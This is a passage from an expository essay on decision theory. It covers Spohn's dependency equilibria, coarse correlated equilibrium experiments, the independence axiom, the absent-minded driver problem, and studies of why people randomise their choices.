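Suppose the woman and her twin are each equally likely to cooperate or defect, and their acts match with probability 5/7. Cooperating is worth 3 · 5/7 = 15/7 and defecting is worth 5 − 4 · 5/7 = 15/7, so this is a dependency equilibrium. If the twins always matched by reading a shared coin, this would not be a dependency equilibrium, because cooperating would be worth 3 and defecting only 1. It would not be a correlated equilibrium either, because on Aumann's test a player would gain by defecting when the coin lands on "cooperate".

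Mutual cooperation is harder to test because nobody defects, so probabilities conditional on defecting are undefined. Spohn solves this by treating it as the limit of cases in which every pair of acts has positive probability. For example, suppose both defect with probability 0.01, each defects alone with probability 0.0001, and otherwise both cooperate. Given that the woman cooperates, her twin almost certainly does too, and her expected payoff is nearly 3. Given that she defects, he defects with probability 0.01/0.0101, or about 0.99, and her expected payoff is about 1.04. If the probability of mutual defection shrinks to zero and the probability of defecting alone shrinks much faster, these payoffs approach 3 and 1, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

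By a similar construction, he proves that any pair of outright acts qualifies if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, both drivers can give way and get 6 each, because each gets only 14/3 in the mixed equilibrium. No mediator could achieve this outcome under Aumann's test.

This makes dependency equilibria easy to find but limits what they can justify. The definition requires only that *some* series of cases leads to mutual cooperation in this way. In another series, a player who defects might usually meet a cooperator, and defecting would then look better. The proof therefore shows that cooperators can hold beliefs that support cooperation, but it gives them no reason to hold those beliefs.

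Some dependency equilibria are also very bad. In the picnic game, where the twins get 1 only if they bring different things, suppose they always bring the same thing and are equally likely to bring bread or wine. Each act then has an evidential value of 0, and since neither is better than the other, this is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn finds similar cases in other games and concentrates on dependency equilibria for which no other would be better for both players.

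### Spohn's causal justification

A dependency equilibrium seems to require each player's act to influence the other's, which is impossible. Spohn replies that a causal graph can appear to contain a loop because it leaves something out. If a decision causes both an act and some other event, and we delete the decision from the graph, we have to draw an arrow between its two effects. He therefore gives the decision its own node and asks which decision, rather than which act, has the best expected payoff.

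Spohn applies this to Newcomb's problem, among other cases. An agent may believe she has long been committed to taking one box, and the predictor may have noticed this. Her decision then caused both her taking one box and the million being there, so it was the better decision even on a causal calculation. Spohn had defended taking both boxes since 1978 and changed his mind because of this argument. He still recommends taking both if some earlier factor caused the decision and the prediction separately, which is how Ellery Eells had described the problem.

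In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he draws a double arrow between the players' decisions. He treats each decision as taking place over time, so influence can pass back and forth between the decisions, although neither act influences the other. He argues that if the decisions are entangled in this way, both players do best by deciding to cooperate.

Spohn reports that most people were incredulous, and he answers them in an imaginary dialogue. His opponent begins with the toxin puzzle, in which an agent receives $10,000 if at midnight she intends to drink an unpleasant toxin at noon the next day. By noon the money no longer depends on whether she drinks, so the opponent says she should decide again and not drink it. Spohn grants that she can decide again but denies that she should, because her original decision included not reopening the question. The opponent suggests that she would need a way to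 bind herself, such as telling a friend to return the money if she doesn't drink. Spohn answers that seeing why the commitment is rational is enough to commit her.

The opponent then asks how someone who has never heard of Newcomb's problem could already have decided what to do. Spohn admits that this sounds odd, but replies that a decision need not be a mental event and that the predictor could infer what the agent would do from her general rationality.

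The Prisoner's Dilemma raises a further difficulty. The prisoners sit in separate cells and cannot communicate, which suggests that their decisions are as independent as their acts. Spohn accepts that they should defect if they see their situation this way. He says they need not, and that it is rational for them to see their decisions as entangled because each can then expect more. But whether one prisoner's decision influences the other's is a question of fact, and the benefit of believing in the influence is not evidence for it. If the prisoners are alike only because of a common upbringing, their situation is closer to Eells's version of Newcomb's problem, for which Spohn himself recommends the causal answer.

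### Where correlation could come from without a device

Two people can act alike without a mediator or any influence on each other. Brandenburger (2006), in *How Much Coordination is Possible via Correlation?*, quotes an example of Aumann's in which two players went to the same business school. A third player doesn't know what the school teaches, so he can't guess what either will do, but he expects them to do the same thing.

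Brandenburger treats a background like this as a pair of signals, one for each player. He assumes that once we know both signals, one player's act gives no further information about the other's. He and Amanda Friedenberg show that, under this assumption, independent signals lead to independent acts. An observer who thinks the acts are correlated must therefore think the signals are correlated too. In a simple game like Chicken, suitable signals can produce any correlation, since each player's signal could be the name of the act that player will do.

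This is no longer true if each player also observes something privately during the game. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a private coin and then say yes or no. An observer believes the following about their answers.

| | Bob's coin lands heads | Bob's coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's coin lands heads | They never both say yes | Ann never says no while Bob says yes |
| Ann's coin lands tails | Ann never says yes while Bob says no | They sometimes both say yes |

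Earlier signals can't explain this pattern if they are independent of the coins and each player sees only his or her own coin and signal. Take any pair of signals with which both might say yes after two tails. With those signals, Bob must always say yes after heads, since otherwise Ann could say yes after tails while he said no after heads. The same reasoning applies to Ann, so both would say yes after two heads, which the observer believes never happens.

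Brandenburger adapted this argument from a theorem about entangled particles in quantum mechanics. He concludes that some coordination can't be explained as individual choices based on correlated signals. Ann and Bob could produce the pattern by talking to each other after the tosses.

On the same assumptions, a shared upbringing can make a twin track the woman's plan, but not the result of a coin she tosses in private. Even tracking the plan needs an explanation if the plan changes. Zollman describes equilibrium as a state in which each player acts on a true belief about the other's plan. Suppose these beliefs would remain true whatever Ann did. If she changed from a fair coin to laying heads with probability 3/4, Bob would know and would always lay tails. She would lose three times in four, for an average of −0.5, so she has a reason to keep the fair coin. But if Bob kept using a fair coin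 when she changed her plan, she would still average 0. Zollman asks why Ann should suppose that Bob would know of the change.

His most realistic answers come from poker. A stronger player may be able to reconstruct how a weaker one thinks, or may learn her habits over many hands. The professional Annie Duke found that her opponent Erik Seidel always adapted faster than she did, so she switched to a plan that limited her greatest possible loss, and beat him. Randomising helps a player against an opponent who has learned how often she bluffs, but not against one who can read her face.

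If Bob learns from earlier hands, Ann's past play causes his belief, so a causal decision theorist can take that influence into account when planning a series of games. In a single game with a stranger, Ann has no such reason to think that his belief would change if she changed her plan.

### An experiment with a shared lottery

In 1978, Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed a version of correlated equilibrium in which the players decide whether to obey before they receive any recommendation. Each player either commits to whatever act a device picks for her or chooses for herself without learning what it picked. The arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium if committing is best for each player given that the others commit. When each player has only two acts, this is equivalent to Aumann's definition, because a player who does one act regardless is disobeying every recommendation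 of the other act. Spohn's printed definition of correlated equilibrium is the coarse one, but this does not affect his results for Chicken or the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Correlated equilibrium and coarse correlated equilibrium can differ when a player has three acts. Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020), in *Nash versus coarse correlation*, tested coarse correlated equilibrium with a game that Moulin and Vial devised. In each pair of payoffs, the first number is the row player's.

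| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| B | 1, 4 | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| C | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 5 |

The only Nash equilibrium is A and X, which gives each player 3, and it is also the only correlated equilibrium. A device that picks AX, BY or CZ with equal probability gives each player 10/3 on average. The device fails Aumann's test, since a column player told to play Y would expect B and prefer X. But a player who has to decide before receiving a recommendation does better by committing to follow it. If the other player commits, a row player who refuses can get at most (3 + 1 + 4)/3 = 8/3, by playing A.

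The experiment had 264 participants, mostly students at Lancaster University, in seven groups of sessions with different tasks. Each person did only one task, for 20 rounds, and in most of the games the researchers paired people anew each round. A point was worth £1, and participants received their earnings from two randomly selected rounds. In one task, 48 people played the game with an option to commit to the device. In another, 48 people chose individually between £3 for certain and a lottery that paid £2, £3 or £5 with equal probability. The lottery has the same payoffs and probabilities that the device offers each player if both commit.

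An earlier version of the paper, *Coarse Correlation and Coordination in a Game* (Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta 2017), gives the full counts.

| Choice | How often people accepted |
|---|---|
| Lottery, as an individual choice | 681 of 960 choices (70.9%) |
| Device, row players | 119 of 480 choices (24.8%) |
| Device, column players | 92 of 480 choices (19.2%) |
| Device, both members of a pair | 31 of 480 pairs (6.5%) |

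The figure for pairs exaggerates the contrast, because both members had to accept. If each member had independently accepted the device at the lottery's rate of 70.9%, about half of the pairs would have committed. It is better to compare that rate with the 22% of individual players who accepted the device. Acceptance of the device also fell with experience, from about 32% in the first five rounds to 12% in the last five. When both players refused, they played A and X 78% of the time.

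Other groups behaved much as the theory predicts. Without a device, 90.2% of pairs chose A and X. When the device only made recommendations, people followed the recommendation of AX in 145 of 163 cases, but followed BY in only 8 of 149 and CZ in 3 of 168.

Risk aversion can't easily explain why people refused the device, since most people accepted the same risk when it was offered as an individual lottery. Players may instead have disliked the unequal payoffs, since two of the three payoff pairs give one person 5 and the other 2. To test this, Georgalos and colleagues offered another group a lottery that paid two people in the same unequal way, with one member choosing for both. They report that their main result still held, which suggests that inequality isn't the whole explanation. It also held when the same players stayed paired throughout and when the payoffs changed.

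They prefer an explanation based on what each player expects of the other. The table shows the row player's expected payoffs if anyone who refuses the device does A or X.

| | The other commits | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | 10/3 | 5/3 |
| Refuse and do A | 8/3 | 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to commit, and also for both to refuse. Committing gains a player 2/3 if the other player commits but loses her 4/3 if he refuses, so she should commit only if she is more than 2/3 confident that he will. Only about a fifth of players committed, so refusing was usually the right choice.

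The device and the individual lottery are therefore different gambles, although they offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities when everyone accepts. Someone who chooses the lottery is certain to get it, while someone who commits to the device gets that lottery only if the other player also commits. The comparison can't isolate the effect of distrusting the other player, but distrust alone would be enough to make a sensible person accept the lottery and refuse the device.

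In the 2017 version, Georgalos and colleagues suggest trying a game without safe alternatives like A and X. In the only Nash equilibrium of their example, both players choose among three acts at random and get 5/3 each on average. A shared device would guarantee one player 3 and the other 2.

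## Whether preferring a coin flip breaks the independence axiom

If a woman's twin copies her plan but flips his own coin, she may do better by flipping than by choosing either act outright. An agent who prefers to flip for this reason seems to break the independence axiom, one of the four conditions from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility. Write L ≻ M for "the agent strictly prefers L to M". The axiom states that for any lotteries L, M and N, and any probability p above 0 and no greater than 1,

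if L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N

An agent who satisfies the axiom cannot strictly prefer a mixture to both of its parts. To see why, let F be the mixture pA + (1 − p)B, with p strictly between 0 and 1, and suppose she prefers F to A and also to B. Since F ≻ A, she must keep that preference when we mix both with F. Mixing F with itself just gives F, so

F ≻ pA + (1 − p)F

Since F ≻ B, she must also keep that preference when we mix both with A:

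pA + (1 − p)F ≻ pA + (1 − p)B

The lottery on the right is F again. If her preferences are transitive, she therefore prefers F to itself, which is impossible.

### Why flipping to differ from a twin is allowed

In the picnic game, the twins get 1 if one brings bread and the other wine, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the woman's twin always shares her plan and uses a private coin. Each of her options then gives a lottery over what the twins bring.

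| | Both bring bread | Both bring wine | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread outright | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wine outright | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Even mixture of the two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Fair flip with private coins | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

An evidential decision theorist values choosing bread outright at 0, and choosing wine outright at 0. She prefers the flip with private coins, which she values at 1/2. This doesn't break the independence axiom, because the flip gives a half chance of an outcome that neither outright choice can produce, so it is not a mixture of the two outright lotteries with any weights. She would break the axiom if she preferred the even mixture of those lotteries to both of them, but she values that mixture at 0 too.

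The apparent violation comes from treating the acts as the prizes. Her coin does give her an even chance of bringing bread or wine, but the axiom ranks lotteries over outcomes, and bringing bread has a different outcome when her twin is flipping a coin too. A shared coin that both twins read by the same rule would give her the even mixture, and she would have no reason to want it. (A causal decision theorist never strictly prefers the flip in this game, so she doesn't even appear to break the axiom.)

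### The absent-minded driver

A forgetful driver can be in the same position without anybody else being involved. Zollman's absent-minded professor, who must turn after the second of two barns but can't tell them apart, gets 3 for reaching home, 0 for turning too early and 1 for never turning. If she turns at each barn with probability t, her expected payoff is

3t(1 − t) + (1 − t)² = 1 + t − 2t²

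This is highest at t = 1/4, where it is 9/8.

The example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), where getting home is worth 4. The professor can go straight on at the first barn and turn off at the second only if she tosses a coin at each barn, rather than once before she sets out. Her two choices are therefore like those of twins with a common plan and private coins, and the private-coin formula gives her gain over a single toss as 3/16 · 2 = 3/8. She prefers to randomise, but not because she values a mixture above its parts.

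Piccione and Rubinstein credit J. R. Isbell with proving in 1957 that new tosses can be strictly best only if the agent may face the same decision twice on one journey and can't tell the two occasions apart. If each decision comes up at most once, the probability she sets for it enters her expected payoff only once. Her payoff is then a straight-line function of that probability, so an outright choice is at least as good as any coin. The professor's t enters twice, so her payoff is a curve that peaks in the middle. Isbell had in mind an organisation that must give the same instructions to many agents, which is even closer to the case of twins.

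When the professor reaches a barn, she should be 4/7 confident that it is the first and 3/7 confident that it is the second, because she reaches the first on every trip and the second on three trips in four. Zollman calculates that turning now for certain is worth 3/7 · 3 = 9/7. This is more than the 9/8 her plan was worth when she left, so he concludes that she will abandon the plan.

However, the plan is also worth more from her current position. The table assumes that she will follow it at any later barn.

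| | If this is the first barn (4/7) | If this is the second barn (3/7) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn now | 0 | 3 | 9/7 |
| Go straight on now | 3/2 | 1 | 9/7 |
| Turn now with probability 1/4 | 9/8 | 3/2 | 9/7 |

One of Zollman's two figures is an average over trips, and the other is an average over barns. Suppose she makes sixteen typical trips. She turns too early on four, gets home on three and misses the turn on nine, for a total payoff of 18, or 9/8 per trip. On those trips she sees a barn 28 times. The twelve trips that reach the second barn earn the whole 18, and the average over barns counts each of them twice, which makes it 36/28, or 9/7. This higher figure gives her no reason to change her plan.

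Piccione and Rubinstein do the same calculation with their own payoffs and find that turning and going on are each worth 8/5. This result depends on holding fixed what the driver does at the other turning. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes this as the causal approach, in which a causal decision theorist considers acting differently on this occasion but as planned on any other.

The professor might instead reason that whatever she decides now, she will also decide at the other barn. If she keeps her credence of 4/7 that she is at the first barn, turning with probability 5/8 looks best, with a value of about 1.45 against 9/7 for her original plan. This conflicts with what she decided at the outset. But if she turned that often, she would reach the second barn less often, and her credence that she was at the first should be 8/11. The only plan that still looks best given the credences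 that go with it is to turn with probability 1/2, which was worth only 1 when she set out.

Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning appealing and neither universally valid, though they think it obvious that the driver should commit to the original plan. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the considerations at the two stages are different but consistent. Part of the remaining disagreement is about credences. Instead of counting barns, the professor could divide each trip's probability evenly among the barns on it, which would make her 5/8 confident that she was at the first. By Piccione and Rubinstein's method, going straight would then be worth 21/16 and turning only 9/8. Schwarz argues in *Lost memories and useless coins* that the two ways of assigning credences, combined with evidential or causal decision theory, lead to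 four different solutions.

### Coins that do mix the outcomes

Some people prefer a coin flip even when it seems to be only a mixture of options they could have chosen. Zollman describes a father who can attend either his daughter's softball game or his son's concert. He cares equally about both children, so he is indifferent between the events, but he would rather toss a fair coin than pick one. The economists Peter Diamond and Mark Machina gave well-known examples of this kind. If the only outcomes are "he goes to the game" and "he goes to the concert", the toss gives each a probability of 1/2, and his preference for the toss breaks the axiom. Zollman adds that the father may be dissatisfied after the toss, since one child has again lost out and a second toss would again be fair.

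Conflicting values can have a similar effect on someone choosing only for himself. Zollman's example is a traveller who can't decide how to weigh his family against his career. The short trip is worth 1 if only family matters and 0 if only career matters, and the long trip is the reverse. If he values each option by the weighting least favourable to it, both trips are worth 0, while a fair coin flip between them is worth 0.5 on every weighting. The coin flip hedges against his conflicting values in the same way that it can hedge against unknown probabilities.

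Scott Garrabrant, who rejects the axiom, gives the example of a married couple. Alice wants to live in Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. If those were the only options, they would choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, where he would much rather live than in either city. Since Bob will probably get his way with California, they agree to move to Atlanta if the offer doesn't come.

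Garrabrant's rule takes the geometric average of the two people's expected utilities, which amounts to multiplying them when both people have equal weight. Suppose their utilities are as follows.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Without California, Boston scores 2 · 4 = 8 and Atlanta 4 · 1 = 4. With an 80% chance of California and Atlanta as the alternative, Alice expects 2.4 and Bob 8.2, which multiply to 19.68. With Boston as the alternative, they expect 2 and 8.8, which multiply to 17.6. Mixing each city with the same chance of California reverses the couple's preference, which violates the axiom. The rule can also favour randomising. If they rolled a die and moved to Atlanta on a six and to Boston otherwise, they would score about 8.17, slightly more than the 8 for choosing Boston outright.

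Lara Buchak's theory of risk also permits such preferences. It weights the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome by a function of its probability. In Zollman's example, that function is the square root, and the agent faces these two acts.

| | Probability 0.1 | Probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First act | −10 | 2 |
| Second act | 10 | −2 |

The first act is worth −10 + 12 · √0.9, or about 1.38, and the second is worth −2 + 12 · √0.1, or about 1.79. Zollman reports that the agent does best by taking the first act with a probability of about 0.517, which is worth about 2.42.

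She prefers mixing because her weighting function, the square root, is concave. Her chance of getting at least any given amount changes linearly with the coin's bias, so the square root of that chance is concave in the bias, and an intermediate bias can be best. A risk-averse agent, whose weighting function is convex, never gains from mixing. By contrast, when probabilities are unknown, the cautious agent wants the coin as a hedge.

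Buchak's agent would prefer not to find out how the coin lands. If it lands on the side assigned to the first act, she has something worth 1.38 to her and wishes she had chosen the second act.

### Describing how the outcome came about

Defenders of the axiom often reply that these examples describe the outcomes incompletely. Suppose the father values going to either event at 1 if he simply picks it and at 1.2 if a fair toss picked it. He then values the toss at 1.2 and the even mixture of his two outright choices at 1, so he has not ranked a mixture above its parts. This description also explains why he need not toss again. Once the coin has picked the game, going to it is already worth 1.2 because a fair toss picked it.

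The coin then no longer mixes the original outcomes, which is the problem Zollman points out for the traveller who enjoys suspense. The father's options now resemble the woman's in the picnic game, because flipping gives him outcomes that he can't reach by choosing outright. The axiom still applies to him, but it has no bearing on whether he should prefer the toss. To test the axiom, we would have to offer him an even chance of "goes to the game, having simply picked it" and "goes to the concert, having simply picked it", and it is hard to see how anyone could arrange that.

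The same reply can be made to the best-known violation of the axiom, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a certain million euros to an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from each option, so the axiom requires the same preference in both. One can avoid the violation by saying that getting nothing is a worse outcome when one has given up a certain million.

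*On The Independence Axiom*, a recent post on the web forum LessWrong, objects that this move makes the axiom unfalsifiable because it can accommodate any preference. The objection is fair if the description of an outcome may include the entire lottery it came from, since no outcome would then occur in two different lotteries and the axiom would rule out no preferences. Defending Buchak's agent, who has no particular liking for coins, would require outcome descriptions that include nearly that much.

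But redescribing the outcomes is not always arbitrary. In the picnic game, "one brings bread and the other wine" is a separate outcome under the rules, whatever the woman thinks about coins. In the father's case, the extra outcomes depend on his caring how he decided, and he gives independent evidence that he cares if he objects to a biased coin or tells the children about the toss. It would be reasonable to accept his description and reject one invented only to save the axiom.

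### Choosing policies in advance

*On The Independence Axiom* also argues that the agents with the most stable views of their own choices may be those who break the axiom, namely agents who follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses a policy for everything she might observe and carries it out without reconsidering after observing something. The post quotes Garrabrant's claim that every argument for utility assumes that an agent who observes something stops caring about the possible worlds where she would have observed something else.

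The economist Peter Hammond gave the main argument for the axiom in 1988. He considered agents who carry out the plans they make, and who choose at each point by looking only at what is still possible. He showed that an agent who meets both conditions must satisfy the axiom. An agent who breaks it while considering only what is still possible may also lose money for nothing. If Alice and Bob did this, they might pay a penny before the news to change their fallback from Boston to Atlanta, and another penny after it to change back. The post correctly observes that they can avoid the loss by keeping to their plan, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. (The post had first claimed that an agent could also avoid it by predicting her later preferences and planning around them, but it withdrew this after Elliott Thornley pointed out that she might still pay for something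 she could have had for free.)

This shows that people who choose policies in advance can break the axiom without being exploited, but not that they should break it. If Alice and Bob added their expected utilities instead of multiplying them, Boston would score 6 and Atlanta 5. With a chance of California, their policy would score 10.8 with Boston as the fallback and 10.6 with Atlanta, so they would choose Boston either way. They break the axiom because they multiply, not because they choose their policy in advance.

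The absent-minded driver is a clearer example of an agent with good reason to choose a policy in advance, and he satisfies the independence axiom. Wei Dai notes in the LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* that updateless decision theory here amounts to choosing the plan that is best at the start. The driver finds that plan by maximising his expected payoff over whole trips.

Someone who keeps to a policy may do things that look wrong after she has made an observation, but this doesn't by itself violate the independence axiom. In Weatherson's game with the demon, an evidential chooser who could commit herself beforehand would say "Up" even after tails, when "Down" looks better, because planning to do so raises her expected payoff after heads from 40 to 220. The axiom applies when the third lottery in the mixture stays the same, but here that lottery changes with her plan.

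The post concedes that the axiom is almost trivially true for an agent who surveys all possible histories and chooses among complete plans, but argues that real agents live in time and that their gains and losses compound. It therefore recommends maximising the long-run growth rate of one's wealth, an approach its supporters call ergodicity economics. For bets that multiply one's wealth, this means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which is an expected utility and so satisfies the axiom. A person who switches to another function when her winnings add up instead of multiplying can violate the axiom, but that violation too is not caused by choosing a policy in advance.

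### Who randomises

Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, in *Stable Randomization*, tested whether the same people choose to randomise in different situations. They asked 84 people at Ohio State University a series of questions, each repeated twenty times on one screen, and told them that at most one of the twenty answers would count for payment. A person could therefore randomise by choosing one option in some repetitions and the other in the rest. The researchers counted someone as randomising on a question if they chose each option at least three times.

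There were four kinds of question:

- In the first, one bet paid $25 with a probability between 0.55 and 0.8, and $5 otherwise. The other swapped the two prizes, so it was plainly worse.
- In the second, people chose between the better of those bets and a certain $15.
- In the third, they played a matching game against people from an earlier session, knowing what proportion of them had made each choice.
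- In the fourth, they played two games against other people in the room.

Of the participants, 52% mixed in all four kinds of question and 17% never mixed. Depending on the kind of question, 64% to 76% mixed at least once.

Mixing in the first kind of question is difficult to justify. If the better bet wins with probability 0.75 and someone chooses it in 15 of the 20 repetitions, her chance of $25 is 0.75 · 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.25 = 0.625, whereas choosing it every time would give her 0.75. Buchak's agent would not mix here, because she always prefers a higher chance of the larger prize. Fairness isn't a reason to mix either, since the choice affects nobody else. Those who mixed did respond to the odds, choosing the better bet 11.6 times in 20 on average when it had a 55% chance of winning and 15.5 times when it had an 80% chance.

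The third kind of question is the most relevant to correlated choices. The opponents had already played and the participants knew what proportion had made each choice, so no participant could expect her own choice to influence her opponent or tell her anything about him. The game was mathematically the same as a bet of the first kind, yet people mixed more often in the game. When the odds were 55%, a quarter of those who mixed in the game did not mix in the matching bet, while only 8% of those who mixed in the bet did not mix in the game. People who mixed only in the game may have been following a habit of being unpredictable, which is useful against live opponents.

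Agranov and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why people mixed. Some participants might have thought that a losing bet was "due" to win on the next draw. The experimenters therefore tested 84 new people using a single draw for all twenty repetitions, so that this belief would give them no reason to vary their choices. In this group, 45% mixed in every kind of question and 13% never did. These rates were not significantly different from the first group's. In an online version, strong hints in the instructions that the researchers wanted people not to mix also made no difference.

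Another 93 people made their choices one at a time and learned after each whether it was the one that counted, which encouraged them to treat every choice as if it were the only one. The share who mixed between a better and a worse bet fell by more than 20 percentage points, to about 40%, and stayed there when they went back to making all twenty choices at once. The share who mixed between a risky bet and a certain $15 did not change. So some people seem to have mixed between the better and worse bets by mistake and stopped when they considered each choice separately. Many others went on mixing, and the usual theories of preference don't explain why.
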